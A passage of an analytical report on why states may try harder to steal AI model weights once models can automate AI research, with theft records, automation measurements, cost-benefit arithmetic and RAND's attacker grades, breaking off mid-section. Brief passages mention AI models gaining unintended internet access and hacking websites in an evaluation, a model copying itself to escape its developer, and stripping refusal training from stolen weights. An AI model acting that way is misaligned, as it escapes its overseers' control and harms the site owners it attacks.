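# Why states may try harder to steal AI models that can automate AI research

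## Model weights, their theft, and AI that does AI research

The weights of an AI model are the numbers its developer produces by training it. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, consists almost entirely of these numbers, usually hundreds of billions or more, plus a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Security researchers have therefore warned for years that states would try to steal weights, much as they steal aircraft designs. The warning matters more now that AI systems do part of the work of AI researchers, because a state that steals one of these systems gets both its current abilities and help in building the next one. Whether that will make states try harder, and how much harder, depends partly on facts about the file of weights, past thefts, and how much of AI research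 is actually automated.

### What a thief gets, and what the thief still needs

Training starts with the weights set to random numbers. The developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare the next word it predicts with the word that actually follows, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, can take tens of thousands of chips working for months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a fixed list of numbers containing everything the model learned, so a copy of them has the same abilities as the original.

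Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. The developers of the strongest models do not publish their size, but a trillion weights stored at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could almost certainly run the model without the developer's help. Several developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and companies all over the world run these open-weight models without help from whoever trained them. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, block their requests and close their accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. Further training can also remove the model's own tendency to refuse requests.

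Someone who steals only a model's weights does not get the training data, the code, or the algorithmic insights, held in documents and in people's heads, that were used to make it. Nobody can simply work these out from the weights.

The thief also needs hardware, and a stolen frontier model is close to useless without a data centre. A single copy of the one-terabyte model would nearly fill a server of eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. Many universities could afford one such server, but a state that wanted the model to do the work of a research laboratory would need thousands, plus more chips for the experiments that the copies design. Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips in 10,000 servers would need up to 56 megawatts, before cooling. The thief would also need software that splits the model across many chips and keeps them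 all busy, which is harder to write if the developer built the model for another make of chip. A thief who already has several data centres could put the model to use very quickly.

### The public record of weight theft

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights had, however, leaked without a break-in at a developer. Meta was sharing its LLaMA model only with approved researchers when somebody posted the files on a public forum in March 2023.

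The closest newer case dates from October 2026. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered a break-in on 6 October. On 24 October intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them, and ran their own job there. Investigators traced the attack to a well-known criminal group that works for money, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Greig's account mentions datasets and other AI-related data. Two Chinese-language reports, 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, add that the intruders also reached incomplete model weights belonging to some of the customers. So criminals have now reached model weights, but only partial ones held by a hosting company rather than a frontier developer, and nobody has attributed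 the attack to a state.

The criminals were mainly after access to AI models. Fireworks links the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's access and resell it while the company pays the bill. Greig reports that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. For a gang, this is a better business than stealing weights because the victim supplies the chips as well as the model. A state with its own data centres has more reason to want the weights.

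The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so the developer may notice nothing. An intelligence service has no wish to sell the file or boast about it, and can run the model on machines that no outsider sees. If the state's own companies later release better models, the improvement looks like ordinary progress. A developer that does discover the theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation, or because its government does not want to reveal how it knows. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft by a state had a one in five chance of becoming public. The lack of a confirmed case would then lower the odds that a theft has happened by only a fifth.

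Some evidence also suggests that AI companies miss things on their own systems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI blogger thezvi (2026), points out that Anthropic's own models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before the company noticed. It noticed because trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The models made no great effort to hide, and a patient foreign intelligence service would presumably be harder to spot.

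Even a detected intrusion takes time to understand. According to 杨, Fireworks spotted the second break-in on the day it happened. But Notion, a software company that used Fireworks to run open-weight models, did not learn until 6 November that the intruders might have reached Notion's customers' data.

### How much AI research AI does in late 2026

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides this work into deciding what to pursue, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating the findings. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* describes as the point where a model designs and builds its successor with little human input.

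No company had announced reaching that point by December 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not expect it in 2026. In May, he guessed in *Import AI 455* that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably as a demonstration with a model well behind the frontier (Clark, 2026).

OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had its "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning under human supervision. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, for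 every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

OpenAI published a second round of measurements on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring a training run for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that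 runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not be due to better models alone.

The agents were weakest at writing code to run and serve a model, which is the first thing anyone with a stolen model has to do. A state that stole such a model in late 2026 would still have needed good engineers of its own to run it at scale.

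It would also have needed a lot of computing power. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, about four times the mid-August figure, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. To give 1,000 researchers the median amount, a state would need chips that could deliver $2.4 million of use a day at those prices, though running the chips itself would presumably cost it less.

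OpenAI asked the researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. At face value, the second answer means that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without. That is a research multiplier of roughly 1.7, meaning that a developer has about 1.7 times as much research labour with the model as without it. Given the 3.1 agent-days per human day, it also implies that a day of an agent's work was worth perhaps a fifth of a day of a person's. This is rough arithmetic based on a hypothetical question, but it suggests why counting agents overstates what they contribute.

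AI speeds up research progress by less than it speeds up research labour, because experiments need chips however many researchers there are to design them. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other obstacles are removed. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. When the company later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic (2026) still placed the model "well below" its human researchers and engineers.

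Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements, so they have to rely on the companies' methods, and Anthropic's earlier method had flaws. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR, an organisation that independently tests AI models, criticised the survey. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought 1% and someone who thought 49% had to choose the same answer. A table in the survey asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic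 asked those five to clarify what they had meant. One of them never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that as a no, a mistake that METR (2026) singled out in its summary.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a field of research. METR had questioned whether staff can judge how much AI helps them, and the same doubt applies to OpenAI's question about giving up colleagues. In July, METR (2026) wrote that there were many credible claims that AI had begun to speed up progress in algorithms, and that it was hard to tell by how much.

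METR objected to Anthropic treating full automation as the thing to rule out, and this matters more for theft than the dispute over survey design. Progress could already be far faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. A state with capable research directors of its own therefore has no reason to wait for a model that can do everything.

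A state may also find that the model it wants is not for sale. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic's August report described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release. Thezvi notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released, scored 50.3%. A foreign laboratory can buy access to a public model or train its own model on that model's answers, but it would have to infiltrate the company to use a model kept inside it.

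### Which states, how much money, how much risk

If model weights become more valuable, more states might try to steal them. Only a few have the chips to make full use of a stolen research model, but some that were content to buy access, or to wait for open-weight models to catch up, might decide that this is no longer enough. States might also spend more on a theft. RAND, an American research institute, grades attackers from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and a bigger prize could lead states to mount operations higher on that scale, against whatever defences the companies have by then. Governments might also accept a higher risk of being caught and facing sanctions, retaliation or sabotage. Any of these changes could happen without the others. No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, so the evidence has to come from calculation, from the Soviet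 effort to steal the atomic bomb, and from what states and companies already do to get hold of each other's AI.

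## What a stolen research model is worth to a state that is behind

A state could have many reasons to steal a model's weights, and most have little to do with AI research. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post by Banerjee, lists seven possible motives. A thief could remove the model's safety training and use the model for surveillance or weapons work, sell the weights to another state, or publish them out of a belief that AI should be open. The model might also copy itself to another data centre to escape its developer. Banerjee doubts two other motives. Selling public access would probably lose money, because a state such as Russia has too few chips to undercut OpenAI on price, and a thief would learn little from the weights alone about how the developer made them.

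The remaining benefit of theft is early access to a model that its developer has not released. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using a future "GPT-8" internally, with a research multiplier of five. A country that is behind could steal the model, use it for its own AI research, and might overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks the model may not be so valuable to steal without that effect on research.

The argument goes back at least to *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not help China much. He worried far more about the theft of a model that could do an AI researcher's job, just before such models set off very fast progress. He argued that China could then automate its own research at once, even from far behind, and erase the American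 lead. He expected every intelligence agency to make AI its top priority once governments foresaw this.

A laboratory would almost certainly rather have a model that can do research than one that can't. It is much less clear that stealing one would erase the American lead, because that depends on the thief's chips and on how good its own AI already is. Aschenbrenner partly addressed this by arguing that China might build data centres faster than the United States. The link between automated research and theft has since become part of ordinary policy advice. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility.

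### The catch-up gain and the speed-up gain

Stealing any model better than its own gives a state an immediate catch-up gain. Say its best model is six months behind the leader's. Once its engineers have the stolen model running, its analysts, programmers and weapons designers can use abilities they would otherwise have waited six months for. After those six months, the state would have had an equally good model of its own, so the stolen one would be worth almost nothing. A state can also get part of this gain in cheaper ways. Chinese companies have saved time and money through distillation, training their models on the answers of American ones, according to an advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

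A stolen model speeds up the thief's AI research only if it can do such research itself, and the gain builds up gradually. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for the thief's laboratories, which find better training methods sooner. They keep those methods after the model is out of date, so years later the state could still be ahead of where it would have been without the theft. By contrast, stealing GPT-4 in 2024 would have given China a good chatbot for some months and hardly any help in building the next one.

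### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the rule behind them is deliberately simple. Suppose that, with a fixed stock of chips for experiments, the pace of progress rises with research labour to the power 0.4:

pace = (research multiplier)^0.4

A laboratory with no help from AI has a multiplier of 1 and a pace of 1. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the labour less than doubles the pace. Over six months, the thief gains 6 × (pace − 1) extra months of progress, measured at its old pace.

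Over half a year, a stolen model with a multiplier of 1.1 raises the thief's pace by a factor of 1.04, which adds about 0.2 months of progress, or a week. A multiplier of 2 raises the pace by a factor of 1.32 and adds 1.9 months. Banerjee's fivefold model raises it by a factor of 1.90 and adds 5.4 months, so the thief makes nearly a year's progress in half a year. What OpenAI's researchers said they would give up to keep their agents implies a multiplier of roughly 1.7, which would add about 1.4 months.

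The exponent of 0.4 is a guess, but it is close to the value implied by a formula in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In that formula, computing power has an exponent of about two thirds, which leaves about one third for labour if doubling both inputs doubles research output. With an exponent of one third, the fivefold model would be worth 4.3 months.

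Banerjee writes of a thief speeding up its AI research fivefold, which could mean five times the labour or five times the pace. Five times the pace would give 24 extra months of progress in six months, and under the rule above it would take about 56 times the labour. People who quote research multipliers without saying which they mean can easily differ by a factor of four on the value of a theft.

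The estimate of 5.4 months also applies only to a thief with no useful research AI of its own. By late 2026 that was unrealistic for any serious competitor, since anyone with enough chips could download an open-weight model. If the follower's own AI already gives a multiplier of 3, its pace is already 1.55, and the stolen model, with a multiplier of 5, adds only about 2.1 months over six. Even this overstates the gain, because the follower's models would have kept improving without the theft. If their multiplier would have risen steadily from 3 to 5 over the six months, the gain is about one month.

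The thief's supply of chips matters as much. A multiplier of 5 means AI does four units of research labour for every unit that people do. A thief that can run only a quarter as many copies per researcher gets one unit of AI labour for each human unit, so its multiplier is 2. The stolen model may also be useful for less than six months, for example if an equally good open-weight model comes out.

| Who steals the fivefold model | Extra months of progress |
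|---|---|
| No research AI of its own, as many chips per researcher as the developer, six months' use | 5.4 |
| The same, but only three months' use | 2.7 |
| The same, with six months' use but a quarter of the chips for running it | 1.9 |
| A quarter of the chips and three months' use | 1.0 |
| Own AI already gives a multiplier of 3, six months' use | 2.1 |
| Own AI would have risen from 3 to 5 during the six months | 1.0 |

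A stolen research model is worth most to a state with plenty of chips but poor AI of its own. Few states are in that position, because those with enough chips have usually used them to train or run decent models.

A follower may also care less about its own pace than about the gap between itself and the leader. Without a theft, a leader with the fivefold model would gain 5.4 months on a follower with no research AI every six months, even if both had the same chips. If the follower steals the model and can run it at full scale, the gap stops widening until the leader has something better. If the follower has only a quarter of the leader's chips, the leader would still gain about 3.5 months every six months. Aschenbrenner's claim that the lead would vanish therefore holds only for a thief with about as many chips as the leader, and only until the leader's next model.

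### Whether scarce chips cap the speed-up

The example's weakest assumption is that adding research labour keeps helping when the number of chips for experiments stays the same. A thousand extra researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A standard formula for research output R from computing power C and labour L, with the weights of the example, is

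R = (0.6 × C^ρ + 0.4 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the power rule used above, with exponents of 0.6 for chips and 0.4 for labour. If σ is 2, researchers can do a lot to make up for missing chips, and the fivefold model adds 7.4 extra months over six months. If σ is 0.5, the same model adds 2.8 months, and even unlimited research labour would add only 4. If σ is near zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of chips grows with it.

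*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, for frontier AI research. Two versions of its model gave opposite results. In the baseline version, computing power and labour were strong substitutes. In the version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was about zero, which means extra labour could barely make up for a shortage of computing power. Both estimates rest on little data, especially on research computing and wages. The right estimate depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, a fixed stock of chips still allows many tests. If methods must be tested at nearly full scale to be trusted, each test takes up more of that stock with every new generation of models.

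Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if chips and labour are complements, any acceleration driven by software alone lasts only until chips run short. Epoch knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, but pointed out that inputs in other parts of the economy are often complements. That evidence is suggestive at best, because AI researchers routinely redesign their experiments to use less compute, an option factories don't have with machinery.

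A second line of research examines whether AI progress could accelerate itself without more chips, which economists of AI call a software intelligence explosion. The usual test is r, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, automated research would keep speeding up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of this work, cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. But according to a calculation in the Effective Altruism Forum post, allowing for scarce computing power cuts the returns to about a third, which would put that whole range below 1. The review describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and concludes that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

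Gaining two months may be worthwhile for a state that steals a model, even if there is no intelligence explosion and progress then returns to its old pace. If an explosion is possible, being a few months behind when it starts could be far more damaging, so a government that thinks this even moderately likely has a reason to value the model well above what the table implies.

A chip shortage hurts a state with few chips more than it hurts the developer, because the chips have several jobs at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments, for running models and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the research labour that AI supplies as the quantity of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A state that steals a model gets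 the efficient software but has to find the chips itself. This model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so if anything it overstates how much a stolen model would help a state that is short of them.

Suppose the thief moves a fifth of its experiment chips to running the stolen model. Under the power rule, running fewer experiments cuts its pace by about 13%. Over six months, the fivefold model then gives the thief 4 extra months of progress rather than 5.4. A model with a multiplier of 1.1 that needed as many chips would set the thief back about half a month over the same period. So a state short of chips has good reason to ignore models that help a little with research, and to take an interest once they help a lot.

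A stolen model can partly get round the shortage. Training a frontier model from scratch is the most expensive experiment, and a state that steals the weights starts with a trained model. It can then test new ways of training that model further, which usually cost much less and can still produce large improvements. This is a reason to doubt that the gain would be close to zero, even if Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate is right about full-scale experiments.

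### What the weights do not reveal

A state that steals a model still doesn't know how to make it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), distinguishes stealing weights from stealing insights, such as a better training method or a new way to select data. Weights give the thief an ability it can use straight away, with no research of its own. An insight gives no ability until somebody builds a model with it, but it can then improve successive generations of models.

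The stolen file shows how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. But training leaves behind only the final numbers. They don't record which texts the developer used or discarded, the order in which the model saw them, how the developer scored the model's answers during later training, or which ideas it tried and dropped. Very different training runs can produce models that behave much alike, so a thief can't reliably work out from the model how it was trained. However, Banerjee mentions that if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might get secrets out by asking the model for them.

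Algorithmic insights are very valuable to a state that is behind because they let it train models with fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. A laboratory that obtained a year's worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with about a third of the chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that America's secrets would be worth as much to China as a data centre at least ten times larger, which is about two years of progress at that rate. That seems high for a country whose companies publish good research, but it isn't absurd if the leading companies stop publishing theirs.

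Research insights are easier to steal than model weights in some ways. Some of the 20 experts RAND consulted said that an important idea could leak through a phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND's researchers can imagine a company protecting its weights much more strongly than its insights. For a state planning to build its own frontier models, the people who know those insights may well be an easier target than the weights.

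Automated research makes the choice between stealing a model's weights and stealing its developer's methods less stark. An ordinary model helps its thief only until a better one comes along. A research model can help the thief's staff rediscover the developer's methods, or find others, so its weights start to have lasting value, as the methods do. The methods are still worth stealing, because a thief who has them as well can skip months of work and use the stolen model on problems the developer hasn't solved. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too.

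### Three kinds of thief

A close rival with many chips, which describes China better than any other country, can run thousands of copies of a stolen model. It has engineers who can adapt them to its own hardware and research directors who know what to ask of them. Its own models are already good, so it may gain only one or two months rather than five. But those months are worth more to it than to anyone else, because a state that is three months behind might use them to take the lead at some point, or at least believe that it could, while a state that is two years behind would still be nearly two years behind.

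A state may also be very good at stealing models but have hardly any chips to run them on. With a tenth of the developer's capacity per researcher, it gets a multiplier of 1.4 from the fivefold model, and less than one extra month of progress over six months. The theft would hardly be worth a major operation if the state wanted only to speed up its research and had to run the model itself.

An intelligence service that steals a model could sell it instead of using it. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million, and assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would be interested. The price would be low if free open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, though a model kept for internal research might be further ahead of them than the developer's public models are. The service could also trade the weights for weapons, diplomatic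 support or time on the buyer's chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly point out that a thief without the resources to use stolen insights can pass them to somebody better equipped.

A state that has no use for a research model may still try to steal one to sell, so a count of data centres will not identify every state that might try. Such a sale would be awkward because the file is easy to copy. The seller could sell it again to the buyer's rivals, and the buyer could pass it on, so neither could count on keeping it exclusive for long. The buyer would also want to test the model first, which the seller could allow by running it and letting the buyer ask it questions. A buyer with a good intelligence service might prefer to steal the model secretly instead of buying it.

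A criminal group has neither the chips nor a research programme, and it doesn't need the weights for the kind of resale that Fireworks suffered. If it did get a frontier model, it might demand a ransom from the developer or offer the file to a government. Offering the model openly would be risky. Banerjee notes that a developer can train a model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any suspicious service to check whether it runs a stolen copy. Automated research raises the price a gang could ask from a state but otherwise changes very little for the gang.

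### Hacking and codebreaking as rival motives

A state might also steal a model for hacking rather than research. A model that is good at finding flaws in software could help an intelligence service break into ministries, banks and power companies, and the service might need to run only a few dozen copies. The service would want the weights because the developer could then neither see what the service was doing nor refuse to help. The service could also use the stolen model to steal the next one.

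Codebreaking became a much more serious motive for stealing models in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, called for older encryption to be replaced faster, starting immediately. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries that put existing systems at risk. The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that day that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected encryption. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

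The public knows of two sets of results, and only the unpublished one seems to threaten encryption that people use today. Anthropic had already published theoretical weaknesses in two newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Sabin reports that independent cryptographers found the published attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Neither the companies nor the government has said which standards the unpublished discoveries affect, or whether they break those standards or only weaken them.

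VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress on cracking encryption. The government asked the companies to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

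Codebreaking alone could justify an expensive operation, so a state that targets an AI company isn't necessarily after automated research. But a codebreaking agency might not need the weights. The method for an attack on an encryption scheme could fit in a paper, and the researchers who found it have presumably written it down, so stealing their notes would be enough to begin with. The model becomes worth stealing if the agency expects it to find further weaknesses or needs it to turn a theoretical attack into a practical one. In either case the agency would need a lot of chips, as a research laboratory would.

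Codebreaking could also stay useful for longer than a stolen research model, which loses most of its direct use within months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US government has given its agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. It also quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. New encryption will not protect messages that a foreign service has already copied, so an attack on the old kind could stay useful for decades.

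These motives lead states to steal different things. A service that wants help with hacking can make do with a released model and a small data centre, and a codebreaking agency can start by stealing documents. A state that wants faster AI research will look for the best internal model, needs thousands of servers to benefit from it, and has to steal it while it is still better than the state's own models. If a state with large data centres tried to steal an internal model, that would be better evidence of the research motive than a general rise in attacks on AI companies. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the models that found weaknesses in encryption were also unreleased. One stolen model may serve all of these purposes, in which case its value to the thief is the sum of its value for each.

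### When an attempt pays

A government deciding whether to try has to weigh that total value against the chance of failure and the consequences of being caught. In its simplest form, an attempt pays when

chance of success × value > cost + (chance of being caught × penalty).

The value of a stolen model includes what the state gains by catching up, what it gains from faster AI research, and whatever it expects from hacking, codebreaking or resale. The cost of the theft depends on how capable an operation the state mounts, which RAND's scale of attackers helps to estimate. If the theft is discovered, which can happen even after the state has the model, the penalty might be sanctions, retaliation or even sabotage of the state's own AI projects.

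Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose a state values the catch-up gain from a theft at $2 billion and each extra month of research progress at $1 billion. The attempt would cost $300 million and has a 20% chance of success. It also has a 50% chance of being caught, which would bring a penalty equivalent to $1 billion, so the total expected cost is $800 million. A model with a multiplier of 1.1 is worth $2.2 billion to this state, so the expected gain is $440 million and the state does not attempt the theft. With a multiplier of 2, the expected gain is $780 million, just short of the cost. With a multiplier of 5, it is $1.48 billion, and the state goes ahead. If the state's own AI already gives a multiplier of 3, the expected gain from stealing that last model is only $820 million, and the decision could go either way.

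Under the same rule, a state would spend more to steal a more valuable model. Raising the chance of success from 20% to 30% is worth $220 million to this state if the multiplier is 1.1, and $740 million if it is 5. The state might therefore pay for a longer operation, more recruits inside the company, or several attempts at once.

A failed attempt may also spoil later ones. Banerjee suggests that a thief might have only "one chance", because the companies would tighten security after a theft, but thinks it quite possible that there would be many, since security is hard. If there is only one chance, a state that expects much better research models next year should count losing the chance to steal those as part of the penalty, and might do better to wait. Waiting is less attractive if the state thinks a rival will steal the model first, or that the companies will improve their defences anyway.

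Governments rarely do such calculations, and they may disagree widely about what a month of AI progress is worth. But the rule at least shows how much more risk a more valuable model could justify. If the chance of being caught stayed at 50%, the state in the example would break even at a penalty of nearly $2.4 billion for the fivefold model and at $960 million for the twofold model.

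## RAND's scale of attackers: what a top-priority theft costs

The $300 million cost and the 20% chance of success in the last example were invented. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is the best public guide to what a state would have to spend. Five of its six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at the security company Pattern Labs. The paper sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which are still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the grades unchanged in 2026, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has since proposed a policy for defending AI companies against OC5, the highest grade.

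| Grade | Typical attacker | Budget | Staff | Duration | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | One person with some training | Several days | No estimate |
| OC2 | Lone professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | One capable professional | Several weeks | No estimate |
| OC3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies | Up to $1 million | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | No estimate |
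| OC4 | Leading state services, on ordinary operations | Up to $10 million | 100 specialists | One year | More than 100 a year |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Up to $1 billion | 1,000 specialists | Several years | A handful |

A disgruntled employee also counts as OC3, with far less money than a gang but much better access. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker levels. A company at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack, and one at SL4 can probably stop most ordinary operations by a leading intelligence service. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that someone "could plausibly" claim would stop most OC5 operations.

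These grades are points on a continuous scale, so real operations will fall between them. The grades rest more on judgement than on data. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who held senior posts at frontier AI companies and six who worked on information security for governments. The researchers asked them how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method, showed them draft scores, and then held workshops where some of them debated the results. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

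### From OC4 to OC5

OC4 is routine work for a major intelligence service. The top states can run more than 100 such operations a year, though it isn't clear whether RAND's figure is for each state or for all of them together. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, takes it as a worldwide total. 100 OC4 operations at the full $10 million each cost as much as one top-priority operation.

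An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one, ten times the staff and several times longer to work. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, an operation this large combines hackers with saboteurs, surveillance experts, logistics specialists and people who recruit agents. It can therefore try several approaches at once and use what one team learns to help another.

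Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack methods in nine groups, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, burglary and bribery. The experts put the chance of success above 80% for two of the methods when used by criminals and insiders, nine in an ordinary state operation, and 20 in a top-priority one.

Some of the biggest differences between attackers are in methods that rely on people, such as getting their own candidate hired by the target. The experts gave a criminal gang at most a 20% chance of doing this, an ordinary state operation 40 to 60%, and a top-priority one more than 80%. The two kinds of state operation hardly differ in their ability to exploit software flaws that already have a fix, because both can do so easily.

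These scores rate how likely each method is to bring a thief closer to the weights, not how likely the thief is to steal the model. The experts assumed an average technology company with only basic security (SL1). A real theft would usually need several methods in a row. If it needed three, each with a 50% chance of working, the theft would succeed about one time in eight. With a 90% chance at each step, it would succeed nearly three times in four. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the thief can't try another way in after a failure, but it shows how a moderate advantage at each step can become a much larger one overall.

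The experts also agreed much less about states than about criminals. RAND reports that some thought SL3 defences would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. Secrecy explains part of this disagreement, as many of the national security experts said the public never learns of the vast majority of top-end state attacks they know about. Estimates based on published cases are therefore probably too low.

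### When the extra spending pays

Suppose that an ordinary operation costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of stealing a particular model, and that a top-priority operation costs $1 billion and has a 50% chance. RAND gives the budgets, but the probabilities are only illustrative. Leave aside, for now, any penalty for being caught. Under the rule from the last section, the ordinary operation is worth trying if the model is worth more than $100 million to the thief. Moving up to the top-priority operation costs another $990 million and raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so it pays only if

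value > $990 million / 0.4 ≈ $2.5 billion.

Training a frontier model costs far less than a top-priority theft. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and more recent models can cost several hundred million. A state that stole a model only to avoid spending $200 million on training would expect to gain $10 million from an ordinary operation and lose $900 million on a top-priority one. If saving money were the only motive, AI companies could mostly ignore OC5.

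The cost of training a model understates what it takes to reach the frontier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one model, while analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. But a thief still needs much of that hardware, so the value of the theft has to come from what the state does with the model. A model that speeds up research can plausibly be worth billions.

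The threshold of $2.5 billion is very sensitive to the two probabilities:

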